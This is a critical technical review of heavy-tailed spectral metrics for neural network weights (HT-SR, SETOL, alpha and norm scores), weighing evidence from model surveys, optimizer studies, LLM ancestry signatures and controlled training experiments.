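Regularization is anything that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A common form adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. Martin and Mahoney propose that ordinary training has a similar effect without any penalty, and they call this self-regularization. They treat a trained weight matrix as the sum of random noise and a learned signal, W ≈ W_rand + Δ. As the signal grows, the spectrum passes through five phases, and a sixth represents a failure of training.

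| Phase | Appearance of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | A Marchenko–Pastur bulk with no outliers |
| Bleeding-out | A bulk with some eigenvalues just past its upper edge |
| Bulk-plus-spikes | An intact bulk and a few clearly separate large eigenvalues |
| Bulk-decay | A bulk whose upper edge blurs into a trailing slope |
| Heavy-tailed | A gradual decline over a wide range, with no separate bulk |
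| Rank collapse | One or a few enormous eigenvalues, with most of the others near zero |

Through the first five phases, the Marchenko–Pastur soft rank falls from about 1 towards 0, but the matrix keeps its full rank until the collapse. The edge of the bulk separates signal from noise in the bulk-plus-spikes phase, but not in the heavy-tailed phase, where there are correlations of every strength. Martin and Mahoney model the signal in the heavy-tailed phase as if it were a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries.

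Martin and Mahoney moved a miniature AlexNet through the phases by changing the batch size, the number of examples averaged over at each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Adding an extreme penalty on the weights produced rank collapse. They take these results to explain why small batches help networks generalize.

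The experiment shows that heavier tails and better accuracy can arise together, but not that one causes the other. In each pass through the data, a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500, and each update is noisier. This longer, noisier training could move the weights further from their random start and also improve accuracy, with the heavier tail as a by-product of the training. The extension from one small network to large ones is also tentative. Martin and Mahoney "speculate" that all large, well-optimized networks will have heavy-tailed spectra.

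### Where the alpha thresholds come from

The thresholds for alpha derive from random matrices with heavy-tailed entries. Suppose that each entry comes from a Pareto distribution, whose density falls as x^−(μ+1). When μ is small, a few huge entries dominate the matrix, and the largest eigenvalues are roughly their squares. Squaring turns an exponent of μ in the entries into an exponent of α = μ/2 + 1 in the spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, use such matrices to define three classes of layer:

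| Entry exponent μ | Fitted alpha | HT-SR reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Above 6 | Undertrained |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 | Well trained, ideally near 2 |
| Below 2 | 1 to 2 | Overfitted |

The formula gives an alpha of 3 at μ = 4. The threshold of 6 comes from fits to simulated matrices of finite size. For μ between 2 and 4, the fitted alpha depended strongly on the ratio of the matrix's sides and reached about 6. For larger μ it levelled off and no longer distinguished one simulated matrix from another, so Martin and Hinrichs call a value above 6 "uninformative". Concluding that a layer with an alpha above 6 has learned too little requires a further inference.

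Martin and Hinrichs justify the lower boundary by stating that the eigenvalue distribution has infinite variance when alpha is below 2. For a density proportional to λ^(−α), however, the variance is already infinite at any alpha up to 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. An alpha of 2 still marks the start of infinite variance, but in the weights, because the mean eigenvalue of WᵀW/N equals the average squared weight, and Pareto entries have infinite variance exactly when μ is 2 or less. A trained layer has a finite number of finite weights, so neither its mean eigenvalue nor its weight variance can be infinite, and the step from infinite variance in a model matrix to overfitting in a real network is an analogy.

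The derived parts of HT-SR, the Marchenko–Pastur edge and the limiting relation between μ and alpha, are results about random matrices. Trained layers are not random matrices. Martin and Hinrichs report that the entries of trained layers almost always fit a Laplace distribution, which has light tails, and that there is "no ground truth whatsoever" for the limiting spectrum of a strongly correlated weight matrix. The claims that connect alpha to quality are all empirical, including that better models have lower alphas, that 2 is the best value, and that values outside the range from 2 to 6 indicate a fault. Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, write that the metrics lack a rigorous statistical justification.

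According to Martin and Hinrichs, 80 to 90 per cent of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an alpha between 2 and 6, so an alpha outside this range shows only that a layer is unusual. They compare two language models, Falcon-40b, whose layers all lie within the range, and Llama-65b, which has many layers above 6 and a few below 2. They suggest that Llama's low-alpha layers are overloaded because they compensate for undertrained layers with high alphas, and that the model performs below its potential as a result. Because they infer this fault from alpha itself, the comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it.

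HT-SR also conflicts with the norm bounds. A smaller alpha usually comes with a larger top eigenvalue, and Martin and Hinrichs accordingly report that better models tend to have larger spectral norms, the opposite of what learning theory suggests. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Martin and colleagues that smaller norms imply better generalization. Both can hold for different collections of models, since a trend within each of several groups may reverse in the pooled data. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that the log spectral norm is prone to this effect, known as Simpson's paradox.

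### SETOL: an attempt to derive the layer scores

In SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning), Martin and Christopher Hinrichs try to derive alpha and weighted alpha by adapting the student–teacher model, which physicists developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In the classic version, a fixed teacher network labels examples and a student network learns from them. If each network is a single weight vector scaled to a standard length, their overlap R is 1 when they agree completely, and the student's error is 1 − R. The theory averages this error over the students that training might produce.

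In SETOL, the teacher T is the trained layer under examination. The students S are hypothetical matrices whose spectra have the same limiting form as the teacher's. The overlap becomes a matrix, R = SᵀT/N, and Martin and Hinrichs define the layer quality Q by

Q² = ⟨Tr(RᵀR)⟩,

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The angle brackets denote a thermal average, which gives more weight to students that overlap strongly with the teacher. A layer thus has high quality if similar students tend to agree with it. The quality of the whole network is the product of its layers' qualities. Its logarithm is a sum over layers, which is how they justify averaging the layer scores.

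To compute Q², Martin and Hinrichs have to integrate over all possible students. For very wide layers, a known result about such integrals reduces the calculation to a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail, Q² = Σ G(λᵢ). G comes from the R-transform, which encodes a spectrum much as the mean, variance and higher cumulants encode an ordinary distribution. The analyst must choose a formula for the R-transform that suits the observed tail. With an appropriate choice and further approximations, they recover weighted alpha.

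Their condition for an ideal layer arises from one step in this calculation, where they replace the integral over students S with an integral over the matrices SᵀS/N, restricted to the tail. Such a change of variables introduces a conversion factor, which is a power of the product of the eigenvalues. The factor is 1 if that product is 1, or equivalently if

Σ ln λᵢ = 0

over the tail. Tail eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.8 and 2.5 would satisfy the condition. Martin and Hinrichs call it the ERG condition, after the exact renormalization group, a method that physicists use to simplify systems with interactions at many scales. They conjecture that in an ideal layer it holds together with an alpha near 2, and that the parts of the layer that matter for new data then lie in the tail.

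The logarithms of the tail eigenvalues can sum to zero at any alpha above 1, not only at 2. For an exact power law, ln λ averages ln x_min + 1/(α − 1), so the condition holds when the tail starts at x_min = exp(−1/(α − 1)), which is 0.37 for an alpha of 2 and 0.72 for an alpha of 4. Unlike alpha, the condition also depends on the scale of the weights, and Martin and Hinrichs note that the analyst must normalise them appropriately before checking it.

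"SETOL: A Semi-Empirical Theory of (Deep) Learning" states that its theory does not require an alpha of 2 for the best quality. The evidence for this link comes from observations of a three-layer network trained for the study and of public models such as VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon. In the small network, the paper reports that the signs of ideal learning converge at the point beyond which accuracy begins to fall. However, the ERG condition also often holds fairly well in layers with an alpha below 2, which the paper classes as overfitted, so meeting the condition is not enough to identify an ideal layer.

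The derivation rests on these assumptions:

- Each layer contributes independently to the quality of the network.
- A linear student–teacher model describes a layer of a non-linear network well enough.
- Two standard simplifications from physics are harmless. One averages over possible training sets before taking a logarithm, and the other treats training as very noisy.
- The layer is wide enough for results about infinitely large matrices to apply.
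- The components that matter for new data lie in the tail of the spectrum, and the tail eigenvalues satisfy the ERG condition.
- The chosen R-transform matches the tail and behaves well mathematically over its whole range.

Researchers can test some of these explanations directly. For instance, if the useful components lie in the tail, deleting the rest of the matrix should leave the test error nearly unchanged.

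A deeper difficulty is that the quality Q reflects how closely similar students would agree with the trained layer, which acts as the teacher, without using the correct labels. A layer from a network that had memorised random labels could serve as the teacher just as well. Martin and Hinrichs deal with this by assuming that the layer is typical, meaning that it can also represent data from outside the training set. But a quality score is supposed to help determine whether that is true.

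Martin and Hinrichs propose a check for one kind of atypical layer. Shuffling a layer's weights destroys the correlations among them, so the shuffled spectrum should stay within the bulk expected of a random matrix. An eigenvalue beyond the bulk's edge, which they call a correlation trap, must come from something else, such as a few huge weights or a shift in the mean weight. In a random 1,024 by 256 matrix with unit variance, a mean of 0.1 pushes one eigenvalue to about 3.9, well past the edge at 2.25. Martin and Hinrichs concede that some of these shifts may be harmless.

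### Heavy tails from the optimizer

HT-SR attributes heavy tails to correlations that the network learned from its data. But several other mechanisms can produce heavy tails as a side effect of the training procedure, in which case alpha might reflect the training settings more than what the network learned.

One possible source of heavy tails is noise in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch, and the error depends partly on the current weights, so each step both multiplies the weights by a random factor and adds a random amount. For example, suppose a weight doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, with a little ordinary noise added. It usually shrinks, but occasional runs of doublings make it very large. In the long run, its distribution has a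 power-law tail, where the chance of exceeding a large value roughly halves each time that value doubles.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, showed that multiplicative noise during training can give the weights heavy-tailed distributions over time, even when the noise itself is not heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports gradient noise with tails lighter than any power law, and notes that this is compatible with SGD eventually producing heavy-tailed weights.

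This mechanism would explain the batch-size experiment without reference to what the network learned, because smaller batches make the random factors more variable. Its weakness is that it concerns the individual weights, whose distributions in trained layers look light-tailed, and not the spectrum of the matrix. Hodgkinson and Mahoney left a proof for spectra to future work. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) models the spectrum itself, treating the squared singular values as randomly moving particles that repel one another, and derives a long-run distribution with a power-law tail.

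Heavy tails may not require gradient noise. In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes batch randomness, and still obtained heavy tails. The published version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, attributes them to large learning rates, which produce first a spike and then a heavy tail early in training. It also reports that these spectra can accompany better generalization, so a heavy tail produced by large steps may still be a useful sign of quality.

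In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) followed up this work, which he co-authored, with 330 full-batch runs on artificial data. Most used Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. He recorded the number of steps until a heavy tail appeared. In the formula he fitted, doubling the gap between the bulk and the spike produced by the first step reduces the number of steps by about a third, and doubling the number of input dimensions increases it by about 70 per cent. The formula accounts for 68 per cent of the variation among the runs that developed a tail.

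In Liu's comparison of optimizers, Adam and a close variant produced heavy tails, but plain gradient descent did not at any setting he tried, even when its steps were large enough to create a spike. If this carries over to large networks, a difference in alpha between two models may reflect the choice of optimizer. Liu also refitted the final layer of his networks and measured their error on new data. The error did not fall steadily as the tails became heavier, and the networks with the heaviest tails did not reliably have the lowest error.

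His networks were small and synthetic, and his definition of a heavy tail allowed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of up to 0.35, which is lenient enough to admit even the poorer of the two fits in the five-eigenvalue example. He also proved that Adam's update rule does not by itself guarantee a spread-out spectrum, since some sequences of gradients leave every update concentrated in one direction. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that the tail emerges in an idealised Gaussian setting, but does not claim this for arbitrary gradients.

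### Heavy tails from learned structure

Other studies connect the tail to learning by examining the directions associated with large eigenvalues. When the data come from a known teacher, researchers can check whether those directions match the ones the labels depend on. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks whose spectra stayed unchanged, gained one spike or developed a heavy tail, depending on the training method. The heavy-tailed networks generalized better than the others, and the leading 100 directions of their weight matrix had aligned with the teacher's.

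*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) traces the spikes to structure from the teacher that accumulates over many steps, while the rest of the spectrum stays close to a random bulk. These results support the view that large eigenvalues can represent something learned, but they do not show that alpha measures it, because alpha contains no information about directions.

Learning and the optimizer may well act together to produce heavy tails. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* attributes power-law tails to three independent sources: complex correlations in the data, a lower effective temperature during training, and less randomness in the eigenvectors. We cannot tell from a single fitted exponent how much each source contributed.

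If alpha mainly reflects correlations in the data, it should change when a researcher changes the data but keeps the training recipe fixed. If it mainly reflects the optimizer, it should vary with the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of optimizer, even among equally accurate networks. Alpha could then still predict quality among models where those settings determine which is best, but it could fail to do so across models from different laboratories. Martin and Hinrichs advise against using alpha as an explicit training target, because the easiest way to obtain a heavy-tailed spectrum is to give the matrix a few very large weights.

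## Surveys of published pretrained models

The first large body of evidence connecting alpha to model quality came from other people's published networks. Martin and colleagues published the first such survey in *Nature Communications* in 2021. They downloaded public models, computed the scores with WeightWatcher, and compared them with the accuracies the models' publishers had reported. They liken the method to a meta-analysis in medicine, which pools other researchers' results. Because they didn't train or test any models themselves, they could cover hundreds with little computation. But they couldn't control how the models differed from one another, and they relied on the reported accuracies without checking them.

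### Ranking models within a family

The main results cover four families of image classifiers. Models in a family share a basic design and differ mainly in size. The VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models come with the PyTorch software library. The fourth family, which the survey calls ResNet-1K, is a larger collection of ResNets from a separate public repository. For each family, Martin and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts test error from the score. The first number in each table cell is Kendall's tau between the score and accuracy, where −1 is a perfect result. The second is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical distance of a model from the fitted line in percentage points.

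| Family | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | −0.79 / 0.56 | −0.93 / 0.23 | −0.93 / 0.48 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 / 0.90 | −1.00 / 0.97 | −1.00 / 0.61 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 / 0.30 | −1.00 / 0.11 | −1.00 / 0.16 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 / 2.4 | −0.79 / 2.8 | −0.89 / 1.8 |

The published table gives the number of VGG models as six, but the accompanying figure shows eight. Eight models would give a tau of −0.93 if 27 of the 28 pairs were in the expected order, but six models without ties cannot produce that value.

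In every family, lower scores go with higher accuracy. The perfect rankings cover only four or five models each, and a score unrelated to quality would order four models correctly once in 24 tries and five models once in 120. The 19 ResNet-1K models are better evidence. Of their 171 pairs, weighted alpha misorders about 9 and each norm about 18, which is the strongest result in the table for the scores based on power laws. For VGG and DenseNet, the spectral norm ranks the models as well as weighted alpha does and lies closer to the fitted line, so the power-law fit adds nothing there.

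The table omits the plain average of alpha. Martin and colleagues explain that it predicts trends within such families less well, for example as depth changes. HT-SR concerns the shape of the spectrum, but the best-performing score here multiplies a measure of shape by a measure of scale.

Depth could also explain the rankings more simply. In the VGG series without batch normalization, and in the ResNet and DenseNet series, the survey identifies the shallowest model as the least accurate and the deepest as the most accurate. A user could therefore have ranked these models roughly correctly by layer count, which is given in each model's name. The survey does not compare its scores with that baseline, so it cannot show how much information the weights add.

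Martin and colleagues also use the two ResNet collections to study the effect of dataset size. They describe the PyTorch models as trained on the full ImageNet dataset and the other 19 as trained on ImageNet-1K, a much smaller subset with 1,000 classes. The distinction is probably a mistake. Wilson and colleagues, who took their image models from the same library, describe them as pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and the 2021 survey cites a single reference for both datasets. If both collections were trained on the same images, dataset size cannot explain why the scores correlate less strongly with accuracy in the larger collection. It may be harder to rank 19 varied models than five that increase steadily in depth.

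### The pooled results

Martin and colleagues ran a broader test on more than 450 image models from a repository. Their table of average results is unusable. The printed means of tau and of R² (the share of the variation in error that the fitted line explains) are well above 1, although neither statistic can exceed 1. The preprint and the journal version contain the same values. The RMSE averages also disagree with the detailed results. For the log Frobenius norm, the individual values in the supplement average about 1.4, but the table gives 4.84.

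The number of models is uncertain. The summary table's caption gives 108 models out of more than 400, but the supplement lists 211 models in 17 architectures. The supplement also reports 108 regressions, the number needed to test four scores on 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, so the caption's figure is probably a count of regressions.

The caption also states that the averages include only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the score and test error. Excluding negative correlations would remove the cases where the score failed, and so would guarantee a favourable average. The detailed tables in the supplement are a fairer record because they include seven combinations with only four models each and several negative correlations. They are still incomplete. Martin and colleagues removed two EfficientNet models after inspecting the plots, and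 they dropped every ResNeXt model trained on CIFAR-100 because that series showed no trend with the norms.

The results below are averages of the tau values in the supplement. Here tau compares the score with error, so a value near +1 is a success. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of birds.

| Dataset | Combinations | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
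|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 13 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 12 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.27 |
| All | 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Over all 27 combinations, weighted alpha performs as well as the Frobenius norm. It performs clearly better on ImageNet-1K, where its margin over the better of the two norms is widest for 12 ShuffleNet models, a family of compact classifiers. For these models, tau is 0.85 for weighted alpha, 0.39 for the Frobenius norm and 0.09 for the spectral norm. Such cases support Martin and colleagues' observation that power-law scores do better when models differ in more than depth.

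Weighted alpha's lead disappears on the smaller datasets. On the bird photographs, it ranks the models the wrong way round, while both norms rank them almost perfectly. The bird results cover only two sets of six models, and they appear in the supplement's tables even though its text describes the dataset as omitted. Weighted alpha's strong result for VGG also does not hold on the repository's 12 VGG models, where its tau is 0.42, against 0.79 for the spectral norm.

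The correlations are too consistent to dismiss as chance. Tau is positive in 24 of the 27 combinations for weighted alpha and in 25 for the Frobenius norm, although the combinations are not independent because ResNets appear in all five datasets. The survey therefore gives good evidence that scores computed from weights often track accuracy within a family, but much weaker evidence that fitting a power law tracks it better than a norm does.

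### Alpha from layer to layer

The survey also plots alpha against depth for the least and most accurate members of the three PyTorch families. In VGG, alpha rises from about 2 in the early convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones, then falls to between 2 and 2.5 in the three large fully connected layers at the end. In ResNet152, the deepest ResNet, it stays near 2 until close to the last layers. In DenseNet, it rises after the first few layers and varies erratically, reaching about 8.

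Martin and colleagues interpret these patterns through what they call correlation flow. They suppose that a good network passes information smoothly from layer to layer, which keeps its alphas small and stable across its depth. ResNet152 fits that description. They suggest that DenseNet, which connects each layer to many others, has too many connections and leaves many layers poorly optimised.

This hypothesis came from the plots, so they cannot also confirm it. A direct test would be to remove some of DenseNet's connections, retrain the network and check whether both alpha and accuracy improved. The survey contains no such experiment, and it counts DenseNet among its well-trained families despite its high alphas. Layers at different depths may also differ in shape, and the work on aspect-ratio bias showed that shape can change alpha without any difference in training. Martin and colleagues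 advise caution in comparing alphas across very different architectures. That limits the practical value of the scores, since users choosing between two published models are often comparing different architectures.

### GPT and GPT2-small

Comparing models within a well-trained family can show whether a score separates good models from slightly better ones. To test whether a score can identify a bad model, Martin and colleagues compared two early OpenAI language models, the original GPT and its successor GPT2-small. Both have 12 blocks of layers, but the researchers describe GPT's training data as deficient and GPT2-small's as larger and better. The table gives the average scores for both models and the three larger versions of GPT2, except for the mean alpha of GPT and GPT2-small, which the survey does not report.

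| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | – |
| GPT2-small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | – |
| GPT2-medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 3.82 |
| GPT2-large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 3.97 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 3.81 |

If smaller values indicate better models, the first three scores all rank GPT as the best of the five, although it is the weakest. Among the four GPT2 models, weighted alpha orders five of the six pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.67. Including GPT adds four pairs, all ordered incorrectly, which lowers tau to zero.

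Plain alpha does better on the crucial comparison between GPT and GPT2-small. In GPT, alphas are near 4 in one group of layers and rise with depth to about 12 in another. In the corresponding groups in GPT2-small, they are near 3.5 and no higher than 6, so the mean alpha is lower, as HT-SR predicts.

Weighted alpha fails because it also depends on scale. Dividing it by the log spectral norm gives an average alpha that gives more weight to layers with larger norms. This average is about 4.1 for GPT and 3.8 for GPT2-small, which is the right order. But GPT's log spectral norm is so much smaller (1.72 against 2.54) that its weighted alpha is still lower. Martin and colleagues write elsewhere in the survey that weighted alpha behaves more consistently than the norms on poorly trained models. Their table contradicts this, because weighted alpha puts GPT and GPT2-small in the wrong order, as the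 norms do.

The case is convincing evidence that a small norm can accompany a poor model, but much weaker evidence that a high alpha identifies one. With only one pair of models, any score has an even chance of ranking them correctly, and the survey looked at five scores. Besides the quality of their training text, the models differ in vocabulary size (50,257 tokens for GPT2-small and 40,478 for GPT) and context length (1,024 tokens and 512). Any of these differences might have affected the spectra.

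Mean alpha is also of little use for ranking the larger GPT2 models. It rises from 3.82 for medium to 3.97 for large, then falls to 3.81 for xl, so the worst and best of the three models differ by only 0.01. The number of layers with unusually high alphas increases with model size. Martin and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that the larger models could have absorbed more data. If so, a high alpha indicated a bad model in GPT but unused capacity in GPT2-xl, and a user with only the weights would not know which interpretation to choose.

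### Scale collapse and the distilled ResNet20

Many of GPT's small norms belong to one of its two kinds of layer. Martin and colleagues use the term scale collapse for cases where the weights in some layers change dramatically in size while those in the others hardly change. They first describe it in the compressed ResNet20 mentioned earlier, which was made with Intel's Distiller software. The compression used group regularization, which penalises whole groups of weights together and so tends to make some of them unnecessary. Martin and colleagues count this method as a form of distillation, which they use broadly to mean making a smaller model out of a larger one.

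The original network was slightly more accurate than the compressed one, so the usual trend would give the original smaller norms, but Martin and colleagues report the opposite. Their account is inconsistent. They first say that several distilled layers have unexpectedly small spectral norms, and they later compare the case with the small norms in GPT. But they explain the anomaly by saying that compression made the norms of two convolutional layers "increase spuriously".

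If compression reduced the norms, the less accurate model had the smaller weights, and the case is a counterexample to the rule that smaller is better. If compression increased them, the case fits the rule. Most of the text supports the first reading, but the case is too uncertain to add much to the evidence from GPT.

The alphas are also hard to interpret. Mean alpha is lower for the original network, which agrees with its higher accuracy. But only the original has the two layers with alphas far above 6, and Martin and colleagues take the disappearance of these high alphas to mean that compression improved the model. They also present the case as an example of compression that may damage a model. Both could be true of different layers, but no separate test of the layers shows which ones compression damaged or improved. Because this explanation could fit either result, the observed result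 gives it little support.

### Alpha as a sign of ancestry

Later work extended the approach to more recent language models. The most extensive study of alpha, *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), treats it mainly as a way to identify related models.

Most public language models are made by fine-tuning a base model such as Meta's Llama-2, which means training it further to follow instructions or write code. Zhang and colleagues compute a signature meant to survive fine-tuning. They estimate alpha for each weight matrix with the Hill estimator, using the larger half of its eigenvalues as the tail. A standard language model repeats the same seven kinds of matrix in every block, so the alphas form a table with seven rows and one column per block. To compare two models, they calculate Spearman's rho between matching rows and average the seven values.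 Two models score as similar if their alphas rise and fall at the same depths.

Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b had similarities of 0.97 or more with the original, even after further training on Chinese text. For models trained separately, the values ranged from 0.60 to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues then assigned each of 128 models, descended from eight known base models, to the base with the most similar signature. They were right in 126 cases (98.44 per cent). The errors mainly involved close relatives, such as two versions of Mistral.

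Of the separately trained models, the first Llama of the same size was the most similar to Llama-2. Both come from Meta and have much the same design, but Llama-2 was not fine-tuned from the first Llama. A shared design and training recipe may therefore produce similar patterns of alpha even when models share no trained weights. In the training run that Zhang and colleagues tracked, the pattern settled early, after about 16,000 steps, and later weight updates barely changed it.

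In another test, they added random noise to every weight of Llama-2-7b. When the noise was as large as the typical variation among the weights, the similarity to the original model was still 0.97. They do not report how well the noisy model answered questions, but changes that large would probably do serious harm. If so, the signature identifies a model's family even when the model no longer works.

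This does not mean that alpha contains only family information. Spearman's rho compares the order of the alphas along the network and ignores their level. The noise raised alpha in most layers while leaving the pattern across depth largely intact. The average level could therefore reflect damage or poor training even though the pattern reflects ancestry. (Zhang and colleagues describe layers with large alphas as over-trained, the reverse of the usual interpretation in HT-SR. Their own results fit the usual one, since alpha was high at random initialisation and fell during training.)

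Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict performance. They collected 499 models from a public leaderboard, ranging from 19 million to 70 billion weights, with scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose 249 models whose scores they treated as known and predicted the scores of the other 250. For each prediction, they averaged the scores of the three known models with the most similar signatures, counting closer matches more heavily. The average error was 1.95 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71 per cent, and between 2.27 and 3.25 points on the other three tests. The predicted and actual rankings were significantly correlated in every trial.

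These predictions are accurate, but much of the accuracy may come from shared ancestry. A random split puts fine-tuned copies of the same base model in both groups, so the three nearest neighbours of a Llama-2 descendant are likely to be other Llama-2 descendants, which often have similar test scores. Using the base model's score as the prediction might work almost as well. The method also needs only similarity to models with known scores, so it does not use the claim that a lower alpha is better. A harder test would remove all of a model's relatives from the reference group before predicting its score.

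Zhang and colleagues examined fine-tuned models in two families, Llama-13b and Llama-2-13b, that had gained more than five points over their base. They report significant rank correlations in seven of eight comparisons, all except MMLU in the Llama-2-13b family. (The accompanying table labels its values as Kendall's tau, but they appear to be p-values.) So the signatures can distinguish some good fine-tuned models from worse ones within a family. Ancestry may still contribute, however, because code and instruction models form separate clusters within the Llama-2 family, and a model's score could be predictable from those of its closest relatives in the same cluster.

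The study also measured how well different scores separate the families, using the silhouette coefficient, which approaches 1 when each group is compact and far from the others. Signatures built from alpha reached 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the spectral norm and 0.70 for a plain log norm. Norms therefore also differ by family, which makes comparisons across families hard to interpret. If one family has both lower alphas and better models, pooling it with another produces a correlation between alpha and quality, even if the two are unrelated within each family.

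### Depth, size, data and recipe

A survey of published models can show that a score correlates with accuracy, but the models often differ in several ways at once. A larger model usually has more or wider layers. It may also have been trained on more data, with a different learning rate and for a different number of steps. Each of these differences can affect accuracy and, separately, the spectrum of the weights.

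*Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) links the growth in the scale of a language model's weights, at a given learning rate, to how easily the next word in its training text can be predicted, though the relation fails for computer code. Two models could therefore have different norms because one learned from more repetitive text, regardless of which is better. The optimizer experiments described earlier suggest that alpha can also depend on the training method.

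With so few models in each family, statistical adjustment cannot separate these influences. The five PyTorch ResNets become more accurate as they get deeper, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with depth, including the size of the weight file, would have a perfect rank correlation with their accuracy. Adding families increases the number of models but also introduces differences in design.

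Publication also limits the evidence, because developers mostly release models that have passed their own tests. Badly trained networks are therefore rare in these collections, and the surveys had to use GPT as their main example. The surveys could also include only models with published accuracies. A user who needs a weight-based diagnostic is more likely to have a model from an unknown source, with an unfamiliar design or a fault that its maker overlooked.

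The surveys provide even less evidence about individual layers. Even if a network's average score correlates with its accuracy, the layers with the worst scores may not be the faulty ones. When Mason-Williams and colleagues reset layers, the correlation between the scores and test accuracy was about zero.

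## Controlled populations of trained models

Researchers who train networks themselves can control the differences that make surveys of published models hard to interpret. They start from a base design, choose a few settings to vary (such as depth, batch size or learning rate), train a network for each combination and measure how well it does on new data. The resulting population includes many pairs of networks that differ in exactly one setting, as well as mediocre networks that nobody would have published.

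The early experiments of this kind tested norms and other measures from learning theory, not alpha. They show how norms behave when training settings change and some ways a high correlation can mislead.

### Norms and the generalization gap

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues varied seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimizer, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They used three values of each, giving 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. They trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times and ran it again on SVHN, for more than 10,000 networks in total.

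They stopped training each network when its training loss reached a common low value. If they had trained every network for the same number of steps, the faster learners would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference between networks. The study's target was the generalization gap, which was almost the same as the test error because the networks they analysed had training accuracies above 99 per cent.

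The study compared more than 40 measures and summarised each in two ways. The first is Kendall's tau over all the networks. The second, Ψ, computes tau within each group of three networks that differ in only one of the seven settings, then averages over the groups and the settings. Jiang and colleagues explain the need for Ψ with a hypothetical measure that detects a network's depth perfectly and otherwise guesses. In their population it would reach a respectable-looking tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. The surveys of published models have the same problem, because counting layers might have ranked a family about as well as the scores did.

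The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for norms that need no data. A positive value means models with larger norms tend to have larger generalization gaps, as the bounds suggest. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, then sums these products over all paths.

| Measure | Tau, all networks | Ψ | Tau, only depth varies | Tau, only dropout varies | Tau, only learning rate varies |
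|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Same, adjusted for depth | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 |
| Same, adjusted for depth | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.93 | −0.19 | 0.22 |

The product of spectral norms, the main data-free part of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, correlates with generalization in the wrong direction for all seven settings. For depth, this happens because deeper networks generalized better in this population, but each additional layer with a norm above 1 makes the product larger. Adjusting for the number of layers changes the correlation for depth from −0.91 to 0.91 and leaves the results for the other settings unchanged, so the result for depth depends largely on how the analyst combines the layers.

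The results at fixed depth are harder to dismiss. WeightWatcher's average log spectral norm ranks networks of equal depth in the same order as the product of spectral norms, apart from differences in how the two handle convolutional layers. More dropout and higher learning rates usually reduced the generalization gap but also raised the spectral norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that randomness during training may itself enlarge the norms.

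The product of spectral norms was consistently wrong, but it is still informative because reversing its sign would give a Ψ of 0.48. The best measure in the study reached 0.52, but it needs data because it tests how far the weights can move before the training error rises. A large spectral norm was thus a fairly reliable sign of a good network in this study, which contradicts the usual reading of the bounds and agrees with what Martin and Hinrichs later reported. The Frobenius norm behaved differently, so the direction of the relationship depends on which norm is used.

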